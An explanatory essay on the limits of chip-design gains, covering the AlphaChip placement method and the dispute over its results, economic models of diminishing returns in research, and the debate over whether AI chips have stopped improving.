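- Partitioning programs split the netlist into parts with few connections between them, give each part its own region, and repeat. They are fast but can't undo a poor early split.
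- Simulated annealing moves and swaps parts at random. It keeps every improvement, and it keeps a change that worsens the score by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The "temperature" $T$ starts high and gradually falls. When $T$ equals $\Delta$, the program accepts 37% of such changes, and when $T$ is a fifth of $\Delta$, it accepts 0.7%.
- Analytic programs treat the netlist as a physical system, in which nets pull parts together and crowded parts push each other away. The program calculates these forces and moves all the parts at once. RePlAce, an academic program, works this way and models the parts as electric charges.

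### How AlphaChip works

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned placement into a kind of board game. They published the method in *Nature* in 2021, and Google later named it AlphaChip. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many sequences of moves and learns from the score at the end. One round of the game goes as follows:

1. Software groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block's area into a grid, typically of about 30 rows and 30 columns.
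2. A neural network receives the netlist, the positions of the macros placed so far, and a map of the squares where the next macro would fit. Larger macros go first.
3. The network gives each permitted square a probability, and the program uses these to choose one. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until every macro has a place.
4. A simpler program, which treats nets as springs, places the clusters of standard cells.
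5. Software scores the layout by its wire length and by the congestion in the most crowded tenth of the grid. Lower values of both earn a higher reward.
6. The learning algorithm adjusts the network so that moves that led to good scores become more likely, and the next round starts with an empty grid.

Afterwards, a commercial tool places the individual standard cells around the macros.

The network is meant to improve on older programs by learning from previous chips. Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained it on 20 blocks from Google's TPUs, then trained it further on the new block for a few hours. They report finished layouts in under six hours, compared with several weeks for engineers using conventional tools. Their version of simulated annealing took 18 hours, and its layouts had 14% more wire and 24% more congestion than the network's.

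### Google's figures for its own chips

*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists the TPU generations that use AlphaChip layouts, and The Decoder gives Google's wire-length figures for two of them.

| Chip | Design sent for manufacture | Blocks placed by AlphaChip | Reduction in wire length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 | 3.2% |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 | between the other two |
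| Trillium | October 2022 | 25 | 6.2% |

The v5p entry follows from Goldie and colleagues' statement that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each generation. All of these figures are Google's own. They compare AlphaChip's layouts with those of the company's TPU design team, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, and outsiders can't inspect the team's layouts.

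The two percentages can't be multiplied together like gains from successive manufacturing processes, because each compares AlphaChip's layouts with human layouts for the same chip generation. AlphaChip's wires went from 96.8% of the length of those in the human layouts to 93.8%, a further reduction of only 3%.

### The dispute

The first challenge came from another team at Google, which claimed that well-implemented simulated annealing beat the new method. In February 2022, an internal committee declined to publish the team's paper because it judged that the experiments didn't support the conclusions.

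Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) then tested Google's method independently. Google had released much of its code, and the researchers rebuilt the missing parts. They trained the network from scratch on each test circuit and found that simulated annealing and human experts generally did better.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined the results of these two studies in a critique that he posted in June 2023 and published in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024. He accused the *Nature* paper of cherry-picking, misreporting and other questionable practices. Its authors deny this. *Nature* investigated and published an addendum in September 2024. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal had decided that little needed correcting. Google released a pre-trained version of the network.

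*That Chip Has Sailed*, a reply from the method's developers, argued that Cheng and colleagues had removed the method's main advantage by skipping pre-training. In Google's test on Ariane, a network trained from scratch took 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained one reached in six. The reply also objected to how much computing power Cheng and colleagues used, how long they trained the network and their use of older manufacturing processes. It said that Markov's critique contained no original data and that he hadn't disclosed his role in the internal Google paper.

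Cheng and colleagues answered most of the technical objections with new experiments in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in late 2025.

| | *Nature* paper | First outside test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | none | Google's released network |
| Processes generating practice layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
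| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Manufacturing process | below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

They also trained for twice as many iterations as Google's instructions suggest. Google's engineers had written that extra processes mainly speed up training, and that eight GPUs are enough with the right settings.

The updated study covers three open-source designs in three manufacturing processes. Two of the processes are academic models. For each layout, a commercial tool completed the wiring and calculated power and timing. The next table gives the results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, at 45 nm. The timing shortfall is the total amount by which signals arrive late across the circuit, so lower is better.

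| Method | Wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Commercial program | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | – |

The processor-hours count one GPU as ten ordinary processors. The human experts took less than 12 hours per design.

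Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, but AlphaChip had the smaller timing shortfall in more than half. Cadence's commercial program produced the shortest wires of all in eight cases. It may have had a slight advantage, because Cadence also makes the tool that completed and measured the layouts.

Cheng and colleagues also tested Google's 7 nm version of Ariane and enlarged it fourfold, to 532 macros. AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch on the enlarged circuit. With pre-training it succeeded after 189 hours, but annealing produced a layout with 12% less wire in ten hours, and the commercial program produced one with 22% less in about five minutes. Pre-training helped with a large block, as Google had argued. But on the original Ariane designs, a network trained from scratch reached a good layout about as quickly as a pre-trained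 one, which contradicts Google's report of a large speed-up.

The study found that the score does not reliably predict which of two good layouts will turn out better. Cheng and colleagues took 30 good AlphaChip layouts for one design and compared their scores with the final measurements. By their correlation figures, the better-scoring of two layouts would have shorter finished wires about 70% of the time, lower power 66% of the time, and better timing 53–55% of the time, which is little better than chance. The correlation might be stronger across a mix of good and bad layouts, but a program that is already close to a good layout needs a score that can distinguish between good ones.

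Neither side's evidence settles how well AlphaChip works on TPUs. Cheng and colleagues say nobody outside Google had published a successful reproduction of the *Nature* results by November 2025, and that neither the data nor the code was fully available. Goldie and colleagues maintain that the released code is enough to reproduce the method. They also report a blind internal study from May 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with several ties. They didn't publish the underlying results, and say the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons. The outside tests used processors that may differ from the TPU blocks used to train Google's network.

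Google's 6.2% could be correct even if Cheng and colleagues are right about the method. In their tests, the commercial program's wires were 4–29% shorter than the human experts', so beating engineers on wire length doesn't require reinforcement learning. Shorter wires also don't guarantee a better chip. On Ariane at 7 nm, the human layout had 40% more wire than the commercial one, but its timing shortfall was 44% smaller.

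*Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists later learning methods that train on stored layouts, combine learning with a search through possible moves, or improve a finished layout instead of starting with an empty grid. Cheng and colleagues object that most of this work since 2021 uses old contest circuits and doesn't report power or timing after wiring. The title of another 2026 paper, *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, suggests that researchers don't consider the problem solved.

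### How far from the best layout

To find out how much better a program's layout could be, researchers need to test the program on circuits whose best layout they already know, not just compare it with other programs. In 2003, Chang, Cong and Xie built such circuits for *Optimality and Scalability Study of Existing Placement Algorithms*. They arranged equal-sized cells in a grid and then added nets, each connecting cells inside the smallest possible rectangle. A net of four cells, for example, joins a two-by-two square. No net could be shorter, so the total wire length couldn't be either. They then gave four placement programs only the netlist.

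| Program | Average wire length, relative to the optimum | Possible reduction |
|---|---|---|
| mPL | 1.46 | 32% |
| QPlace (commercial) | 1.84 | 46% |
| Dragon | 2.09 | 52% |
| Capo | 2.38 | 58% |

These averages cover 18 circuits with about 12,500 to 210,000 cells each. On circuits ten times as large, the ratios rose by 0.04 to 0.25, and several programs ran out of memory or time.

The gaps probably overstate what designers could gain on real chips. Every connection in these circuits is local, while real circuits also have long ones that no layout can make short. For this reason, Chang and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to real circuits. Later researchers built more realistic tests, with long connections and macros of different sizes. For one set, they proved that their reference layouts were within 8% of the optimum, and usually within 3%. Programs still fell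 short on later tests, by amounts that depended on the program and the circuit.

Another approach is to join several copies of a circuit and check whether the wire length grows in proportion, as Cheng and colleagues did with Ariane. AlphaChip's layout of four copies had 3.7% more wire than four times the amount in its single-copy layout, and simulated annealing's had 6.4% more. RePlAce's had 2.2% less, so its single-copy layout probably wasn't the best possible. The test only measures how results change with circuit size, so a program that was equally far from the optimum at every size would still get a perfect score.

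Today's gap is uncertain because the programs of 2003 are long out of date. *Advancing Placement*, an essay on the future of the field, predicts more work on measuring progress toward the optimum.

### The effect on a whole chip

Even a large improvement in wire length has a limited effect on power. Let wires account for a fraction $w$ of the power that a chip uses for switching, let a better layout shorten them by a fraction $r$, and let that layout cover a fraction $c$ of the wire. The saving is then about

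$$w \times r \times c$$

If wires use half of the switching power and all of them become 6.2% shorter, the chip saves 3.1% of that power. If the improved blocks contain only half of the wire, the saving falls to 1.6%. Placement doesn't shorten the wires inside macros and standard cells, which the makers of those parts have already fixed, or reduce the power used by leakage and external memory.

The layouts that Cheng and colleagues tested provide a rough check. For BlackParrot at 12 nm, the commercial program's layout had 34% less wire than AlphaChip's and used 5% less power. For MemPool, a design with many small processors, it had 14% less wire and used 8% less power. For Ariane at 45 nm, it had 19% less wire but used 2% more power, probably because the design tool chose larger cells to meet the timing target. Scaled down to a 6.2% reduction in wire, these results range from no power saving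 to a 3.6% saving.

If current programs were still as far from the optimum as mPL was in 2003, perfect placement would shorten wires by 32% and save 16% of switching power, which means 1.19 times as much work per joule. That is a generous upper limit, and a full manufacturing generation at TSMC saves around 30%. Placement gains also stop at the optimum, and engineers have to place every new chip afresh to keep them.

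Besides saving power, shorter wires can make a chip faster. If wires cause half of the delay on the chip's slowest path, making them 6% shorter can let the clock run about 3% faster. A less congested layout may also fit into a smaller area. Google hasn't published how AlphaChip affected the clock speed, area or power of a finished TPU.

Design time may matter as much as any of these. If AI chips improve by 40% a year, releasing a chip one month earlier is worth about as much as making it 3% better. But saving a month on placement brings the release forward by a month only if the rest of the project is waiting for the layout. Engineers also have to specify the circuits, check that they work and prepare them for manufacture.

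### Other uses of AI in chip design

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, changes the circuit instead of its layout. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google applied it to the hardware description of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit, which engineers had already optimised heavily. AlphaEvolve removed bits that the circuit didn't need. TPU engineers confirmed that the circuit still gave correct results, and Google planned to use the change in a future chip.

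Removing unneeded bits can reduce a circuit's area and power use, so this change could improve the chip. But Google gave no figure for the savings. Google also reported that conventional software found the same simplification later in the design process, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it earlier.

Most of the new products and tests of 2026 are about designing chips faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites AI agents for writing and checking circuit descriptions, which the design-software companies Cadence and Siemens introduced in February. It also describes two tests for agents: HWE-Bench, which covers repairing real hardware bugs, and FIXME, which covers verification, the work of checking that a circuit does what its designers intended. Agents that do well on these tests can shorten a project and prevent costly mistakes, but they don't directly raise the number of operations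 a chip performs per joule. Faster tools could still lead to better chips if engineers use the time they save to compare more designs.

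## Why gains shrink: what the cases share and where they differ

Large gains lasted for decades in some of the six cases and for a year or two in others, and one never had any.

| What engineers improved | What limited it | How long large gains lasted | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | Leaking transistors, heat, delays between pipeline stages | Decades, until about 2004 | More cores |
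| Transistor density | Gates that can hardly move closer together, memory cells that stopped shrinking | About five decades, until around 2020 | Several chips in one package, and later perhaps stacked transistors |
| Single-purpose chips (Bitcoin miners) | Almost nothing left to remove except the calculation itself | 2010 to 2016 | Newer manufacturing processes |
| Number formats and matrix units | Rounding errors in training, few bits and little overhead left | About ten years | No clear successor yet |
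| Data movement (attention programs) | A new bottleneck after each fix | A year or two per chip generation | Work on the next bottleneck |
| Placement of circuit blocks | Wires use only part of a chip's power | No large gains since 2020 | AI tools that shorten design time |

### Floors, waste and bottlenecks

Some of these limits are physical floors, such as the thermal leakage that kept designers from lowering voltages much further. Extra effort doesn't move such a limit, so engineers have to find a different kind of device or improve something else, as Intel did when it put two processors on one chip. One bit per number and the shortest possible layout are also floors, set by logic and geometry.

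In other cases, engineers ran out of waste to cut, as Nvidia nearly has with the energy its chips spend handling instructions. Each fix to attention programs made a different part of the chip the bottleneck.

Transistor density ran into all three kinds of limit. Shorter gates leaked too much current, designers had only one dummy gate left between cells, and memory stopped shrinking, so it took up a growing share of each chip. A single slowdown can therefore have both a cause that engineers can fix within a year and one that they can't fix at all.

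Gains can also shrink when every limit is still far away, because engineers have to find each improvement before they can use it.

### Trial and error

Suppose engineers try designs at random and keep the best one so far. Each of the first $n$ attempts is equally likely to be the best of them, so the $n$th attempt sets a record with probability $1/n$. The tenth attempt has a 10% chance and the thousandth has a 0.1% chance. The expected number of records is

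$$1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}$$

which is 2.9 after 10 attempts, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000.

None of this depends on how good the designs are, but the size of each improvement does, because it depends on the probability distribution of their scores. The table compares three distributions. In the uniform one, every score between 0 and 10 is equally likely. In the exponential one, which has a mean of 1, each extra unit makes a score 2.7 times as rare. Very high scores are much more common in the Pareto distribution, which has an exponent of 2, because doubling the score makes it only four times as rare.

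| Attempts | Expected records | Best score, uniform | Best score, exponential | Best score, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 9.1 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 9.99 | 7.5 | 56.1 |

With the uniform distribution, ten attempts reach 91% of the maximum, so the next 990 can add only the remaining 9%. With the exponential distribution, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 2.3 units to the best score. That is a 77% gain from 10 to 100 attempts and a 44% gain from 100 to 1,000, so the percentage gains shrink even though the score has no upper limit. With the Pareto distribution, each tenfold increase roughly triples the best score.

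The exponential column matches the number of records because each record adds one unit on average, whatever the previous best was. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, notes that no other distribution has this property. He then asks which distribution gives constant percentage gains. Let $\bar F(x)$ be the probability that an attempt scores above $x$, with 1 as the lowest possible score. Given that an attempt beats the current best $x$, the chance that it does so by a factor of at least $y$ is $\bar F(xy)/\bar F(x)$. If this chance is to be the same at every level, then

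$$\frac{\bar F(xy)}{\bar F(x)} = \bar F(y)$$

and the only solution is $\bar F(x)=x^{-\beta}$, the Pareto distribution.

Even then, records become rarer, so steady progress needs a growing number of attempts. If the total number of attempts grows at a rate $g$, the best score grows at $g/\beta$. Kortum (1997) developed the model in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant while research employment rose sixfold in four decades.

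The same mathematics can describe falling costs. Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986) explains why manufacturing costs fall with experience by treating improvement as random search among a fixed set of possibilities. If the cost of each attempt is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected lowest cost after $t$ attempts is

$$c(t)=\frac{1}{1+t}$$

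A new attempt beats the current cost $c$ with probability $c$, and when it does, it halves the cost on average. Each success therefore makes the next one about twice as hard to find. Output per dollar is the reciprocal of cost, so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as with a Pareto distribution. But if physics prevents the cost from falling below 0.5, the expected cost is 0.55 after ten attempts and 0.505 after 100. The results then follow the pattern in the uniform column of the table.

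Placement resembles this bounded case, since every netlist has a shortest possible layout. For most other hardware, engineers don't know which distribution they are drawing from, and they can learn little from the early results of a search about how rare the best designs are.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), the economist Charles Jones shows that progress can stay exponential without a Pareto distribution if new ideas combine old ones. If a designer can use or leave out each ingredient, ten ingredients allow 1,024 combinations and 20 allow about a million. If the quality of each combination follows the exponential distribution above, the expected best is 7.5 with ten ingredients and 14.4 with 20. Doubling the ingredients nearly doubles the expected best quality, so exponential growth in ingredients gives exponential growth in quality.

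Chip design has examples of such combinations. Removing fins from standard cells, for instance, gave its full benefit only when contacts were also placed over the gates. But researchers have to evaluate the combinations, and most will be useless. Jones repeats a remark, attributed to the economist George Akerlof, comparing the useless ones to chicken ice cream. Jones's model also requires a growing flow of valuable ideas, whereas Kortum's requires only a constant one. Jones cites rising numbers of patents and publications in support, but Kortum had found little trend in patents filed by residents of most countries he examined, at least up to 1990. Teng, an economist at Yale, suggests that recombining old ideas may also crowd out fundamentally new ones.

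Real engineers don't search at random. They can learn from failures, which makes later attempts better than the model assumes. They also try the most promising ideas first, which makes early gains larger and later ones smaller. The model is therefore better at explaining why gains tend to shrink than at predicting how fast they shrink.

### Designs whose parts depend on one another

Random search gets much harder when changing one part of a design affects others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) extends Muth's model to cover this. In the simplest version, each part affects the costs of $d$ parts, including itself. A designer picks a part at random, draws new costs for those $d$ parts, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls.

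With more parts involved, more new costs have to turn out low at the same time. If all costs in a range are equally likely, the chance of success is proportional to the $d$th power of the group's current cost. Halving that cost makes the next success twice as rare when $d$ is 1 and eight times as rare when $d$ is 3. McNerney and colleagues derived how the total cost falls after many attempts:

$$c(t)\propto t^{-\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\gamma d^*}$$

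Here $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single part, and $d^*$ is the design complexity, which equals $d$ when every part affects the same number of others. The table is for the case $\gamma = 1$.

| Design complexity | Cost after doubling the attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2× |
| 2 | 71% | 4× |
| 3 | 79% | 8× |
| 5 | 87% | 32× |
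| 10 | 93% | 1,024× |

In many industries, costs fall to about 80% of their previous level with each doubling of cumulative production, which corresponds to $\gamma d^*$ of about 3. The total number of parts doesn't affect the exponent. A design with more parts takes longer to reach this rate of improvement, but then improves at the same rate as a smaller design with the same complexity.

In real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. A part can get cheaper when a designer changes it directly or changes another part that affects it. Of these routes, the easiest is the one that disturbs the fewest parts. In the long run, the part whose easiest route is hardest comes to dominate the total cost, so it determines the rate of progress:

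$$d^*=\max_i\,\min_{j}\,d_j$$

where $j$ runs over all the parts whose changes affect part $i$, including $i$ itself, and $d_j$ is the number of parts that changing $j$ affects.

McNerney and colleagues simulated several designs of seven parts, each 50,000 times. In one design, four parts shared the worst value, 2, and costs fell smoothly. In another, a single part had a value of 4, and costs fell in rare, large steps. The same process can therefore produce steady improvement or a long period without progress followed by a sudden jump. Someone who sees only the period without progress may wrongly conclude that the technology has reached its limit.

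Chip designers have long kept dependence between parts low. Standard cells let them rearrange a circuit without redesigning its transistors, and under Dennard scaling a new manufacturing process made unmodified software faster. Several newer methods, such as design-technology co-optimisation and 4-bit training, require more coordination. In the model, these methods have a higher $d$, so the same gain should take more attempts.

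That is only a hypothesis. McNerney and colleagues suggested testing their formula by mapping the dependencies in many technologies and comparing them with past rates of improvement, but there are three obstacles:

- It is hard to measure $\gamma$ separately from the effect of design complexity.
- A coarse list of parts gives a different complexity from a detailed one.
- Researchers disagree on whether to count attempts by production, spending or time.

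The formula also assumes a fixed pattern of dependencies, while real engineers can redesign a product so that its parts interfere less.

### The research behind Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held for decades, which seems to contradict models in which improvements get harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, resolve the contradiction by looking at the effort behind it. They define research productivity as

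$$\text{research productivity}=\frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing the total research and development (R&D) spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers that the money could have hired. For the growth rate, the paper assumes that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years throughout the period.

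By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. The growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its starting level, halving about every ten years. The version Bloom and colleagues published in 2020 has the same figure. Their other estimates depend on which spending they counted.

| R&D counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
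| Main estimate | 18× |
| Each company's spending, weighted by its share of patents in semiconductors | 8× |
| The same, with conglomerates and newer memory-chip makers counted at half | 11× |
| All spending of semiconductor companies, with conglomerates and newer memory-chip makers counted at half | 26× |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347× |
| Intel and AMD, weighted by patents | 352× |

The last two rows are weak evidence about the industry. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the estimated R&D in 1971, so its spending rose mostly because the company grew.

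The patent weighting adjusts for research these companies fund that has nothing to do with transistor density. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 and 8% in 2010, and counting only the semiconductor share of research still gives an eightfold fall. The estimate would still be too high if the data missed more research in the early years than in later ones. Bloom and colleagues included early companies such as Fairchild to reduce this risk, but acknowledge that it remains.

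Doubling the number of researchers may also produce less than twice as much useful work, because some teams duplicate each other's results. When Bloom and colleagues allowed for this by raising effort to the power of 0.75, their estimate of the annual fall in research productivity dropped from 6.8% to 5.1%, which is still about a ninefold fall over the whole period.

A more basic objection is to how progress is defined. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. It asks why anyone should be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million takes more researchers than going from 1 to 2. Measured in transistors added, researchers have become far more productive. Density rose about three million-fold over the 43 years that Bloom and colleagues studied, so each effective researcher was adding over 150,000 times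 as many transistors per square millimetre each year at the end of the period as at the start.

Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. The blog Nintil similarly describes their result as a rise in what it takes to maintain the same yearly progress. Percentage growth is still the natural measure for buyers of computation, because halving the price of a training run saves the same share of the budget at any starting price. But the 18-fold fall doesn't mean that researchers have become less capable or that each idea adds fewer transistors.

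Semiconductors also look better when compared with other fields. Bloom and colleagues describe diminishing returns with the formula

$$\text{growth rate}=a\,S\,A^{-\beta}$$

where $S$ is research effort, $A$ is the level of technology and $a$ is a constant. A larger $\beta$ means that each advance makes the next one harder. Density grew by about 35% a year, in continuously compounded terms, while research productivity fell by 7%, so $\beta$ is 7/35, or 0.2. This means that each doubling of density required about 15% more research effort than the one before. For the American economy as a whole, $\beta$ is 3.4, and for several crops it is even higher.

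Research productivity fell quickly in semiconductors because companies expanded their research so much, not because ideas were running out unusually fast. In the search model, steady growth at this $\beta$ also corresponds to a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.2, which has a far heavier tail than the distribution in the table above. Engineers working on density therefore had an exceptionally rich supply of improvements.

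### Stacked S-curves

Steady growth has depended both on research effort and on engineers moving from one source of gains to another. A single source often follows an S-curve, with progress that is slow while engineers learn to use it, fast once they can, and slow again as it runs out. Gains from different sources multiply, so several overlapping S-curves can produce nearly exponential growth.

In the example below, each source eventually improves performance tenfold, and engineers start using a new one every five years. By time $t$, a source has delivered a share of its total gain, on a logarithmic scale, equal to

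$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-m)/1.5}}$$

where $m$ is the year of its fastest progress and time is in years. No successor follows source D.

| Source | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Years 11–15 | Years 16–20 | Years 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| All together | 6.9 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 1.4 |

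In years 6 to 15, performance grows at a steady rate even though each source rises and fades. The missing successor has only a modest effect at first, and performance still improves 6.9-fold in years 16 to 20 because source D is at its best. Over the next five years, performance improves by only 44%. Strong current growth is therefore poor evidence that new sources are still arriving.

If each source of improvement eventually multiplies performance by $F$ and a new one arrives every $T$ years, performance grows by a factor of $F^{1/T}$ a year in the long run. A tenfold source every five years gives growth of 58% a year. Growth falls to 26% if tenfold sources arrive every ten years, and to 25% if threefold sources arrive every five. For growth to continue at the same rate, new sources have to arrive as fast as old ones fade and be just as large. They also have to speed up work that takes a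 large share of the total running time, because Amdahl's law limits the overall gain from speeding up a small share.

AI chips have followed this pattern so far. Parallel arithmetic units replaced faster clocks as a source of growth, and matrix units and shorter numbers then supplied much of it. But matrix units, shorter numbers and structured sparsity delivered most of their gains within about ten years of one another, so those gains are also shrinking at about the same time.

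The search models explain little about where new sources come from. Evenson and Kislev's *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976) gives the clearest account. Applied research searches within one distribution, while basic research raises its average or finds new distributions to search. In their plant-breeding example, breeders at one station found one successful variety per 2,700 candidates in a newer programme and one per 13,000 in an older programme during the same period. In Kortum's 1997 model, past research can also shift the distributions.

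The models of Muth and of McNerney and colleagues leave this process out. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises them for ignoring the exchange between science and technology. It also describes a simulation by Arthur and Polak in which complex logic circuits evolved only after circuits of intermediate complexity existed. Some new sources may therefore depend on progress with old ones, which would make the arrival of new sources even harder to predict.

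Splitting Infinity's blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that the industry will eventually run out of new technologies, since it has already exhausted many S-curves and considered most of the alternatives. Stacked memory, for example, gets more expensive with each added layer, and the top layers are slower because they are farther from the processor. Optical components are 10 to 100 times as large as transistors, although one beam can carry many signals at once. The post still expects at least 25 more years of innovation in chips, and its author is unsure of the conclusions. A reader objected that much of the argument assumes any workable idea would already have succeeded.

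Bloom and colleagues tested whether new product lines make up for fading ones in the American economy as a whole. If they did, constant research effort would produce constant growth. Instead, effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s while growth slowed somewhat, so overall research productivity fell by a factor of 41. New product lines kept arriving, but they took more and more research effort. The test can't rule out that inventing entirely new products is as easy as ever and that all the extra effort went into improving existing ones, though Bloom and colleagues consider this unlikely.

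### How general the pattern is

Six cases can't show how often gains shrink, because they aren't a random sample. Suppose engineers start using 20 methods in the same year, and ten fade after five years and ten after 30. A list of the faded methods made after ten years would include only those that lasted five years, although the average for all 20 is 17.5 years. Transistor density would have been missing from such a list for most of its history because it was still improving.

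The claim that gains start large is subject to the opposite bias. Methods usually attract attention because they have produced a large gain, and those that never produce one are soon forgotten. If luck contributed to the first result, the next will tend to be smaller even if the method isn't approaching its limit.

Gains don't always start large. Muth's theory allows for costs that fall slowly at first. Bloom and colleagues measured the productivity of cancer research in years of life saved per publication, and found that it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell.

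The six cases also differ in how their gains shrink. Specialised chips best fit the usual description of diminishing returns, with very large early gains followed by small ones. Attention programs fit it too, but only within each chip generation. Clock rates rose fast until shortly before they stalled. Gains from number formats may end just as abruptly, because they are still large and at most two halvings are left.

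When gains stay large until the end, past growth doesn't show that the end is near. Engineers could predict that clock speeds would stop rising only by measuring how much room for improvement was left, as the pipeline studies of 2002 did. For today's AI chips, the number of bits or the amount of overhead that remains is a better guide to future gains than a list of recent ones.

Whether gains are shrinking also depends on whether they are measured per year or per researcher. Transistor density grew at a nearly constant rate per year from 1971 to 2014, while growth per effective researcher fell 18-fold. If research effort had stopped growing in 1971, the formula with a $\beta$ of 0.2 implies that density would have kept rising, but more slowly, by 14-fold in the next ten years instead of 32-fold, and by 77-fold in 20 years instead of about 1,000-fold. The formula doesn't include a physical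 limit, so it can't be used to estimate how far research could still improve a technology that is close to one.

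## Have AI chips already stopped improving?

A dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 2.5 times as much peak performance as one spent in early 2023. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) claims that performance per dollar peaked around 2018, which is wrong if taken literally. Tim Dettmers, who works on low-precision arithmetic at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, also expects no further meaningful improvement in graphics chips. The gains since 2023 are smaller when the number format stays fixed, and much of what remains came from larger chips that draw more power. The newest generation may not perform any more 16-bit operations per watt than the one before it.

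### One-off features

Dettmers argues that chips are limited by how fast they can move data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but a larger memory is still farther from the arithmetic units on average, so it takes longer to reach. He thinks designers could easily put $10^{19}$ operations per second on one chip, a thousand times the 4-bit peak of Nvidia's GB200, but that memory could never supply data fast enough to keep up.

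In his account, chipmakers have kept performance rising since 2018 by adding features that each give a one-time gain. He lists 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, HBM, a unit that copies blocks of data while the chip calculates, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. He thinks any further change of number format will only trade memory savings against speed. He sees remaining gains in better HBM, cheaper packaging and better-organised racks, and expects the rack-level gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

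The dates fit poorly with a 2018 peak. Nvidia introduced 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, and its 2017 V100 already had HBM, so half of the list was on sale before the supposed peak. The V100's tensor cores could do 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The GB200 can do 2,500 trillion, 20 times as many, with the same format and the same general kind of circuit and memory. Its maximum power is four times as high, so it still does five times as much arithmetic per watt.

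One-off features can also sustain growth as long as new ones keep arriving, as with the stacked S-curves in the previous section. Dettmers's argument therefore depends on there being no more to come. He supports this for number formats with his own research into which formats work best for running models, and for everything else with a general rule that steady improvement takes exponentially growing resources. That rule implies that new features will take more resources to find, but it doesn't exclude them.

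### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU programs at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Large training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20% of the chips' peak performance. FP4 training, which developers had barely begun to use, could add gains. Developers trained today's models on older chips, so those models don't yet reflect clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips.

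The points about utilisation and FP4 concern how well developers use chips they can already buy. Raising utilisation from 20% to 54%, the best that Patel and Nishball recorded for large models on H100s, would make training 2.7 times as fast. Huang and colleagues put the speedup from switching from 8-bit to 4-bit training at 1.9 times. Together these would make training about five times as fast, though probably less in practice, because high utilisation is harder to maintain when arithmetic is faster. Developers could make this gain only once, and they could make it even if chips never improved again, so it isn't evidence that chips are still improving.

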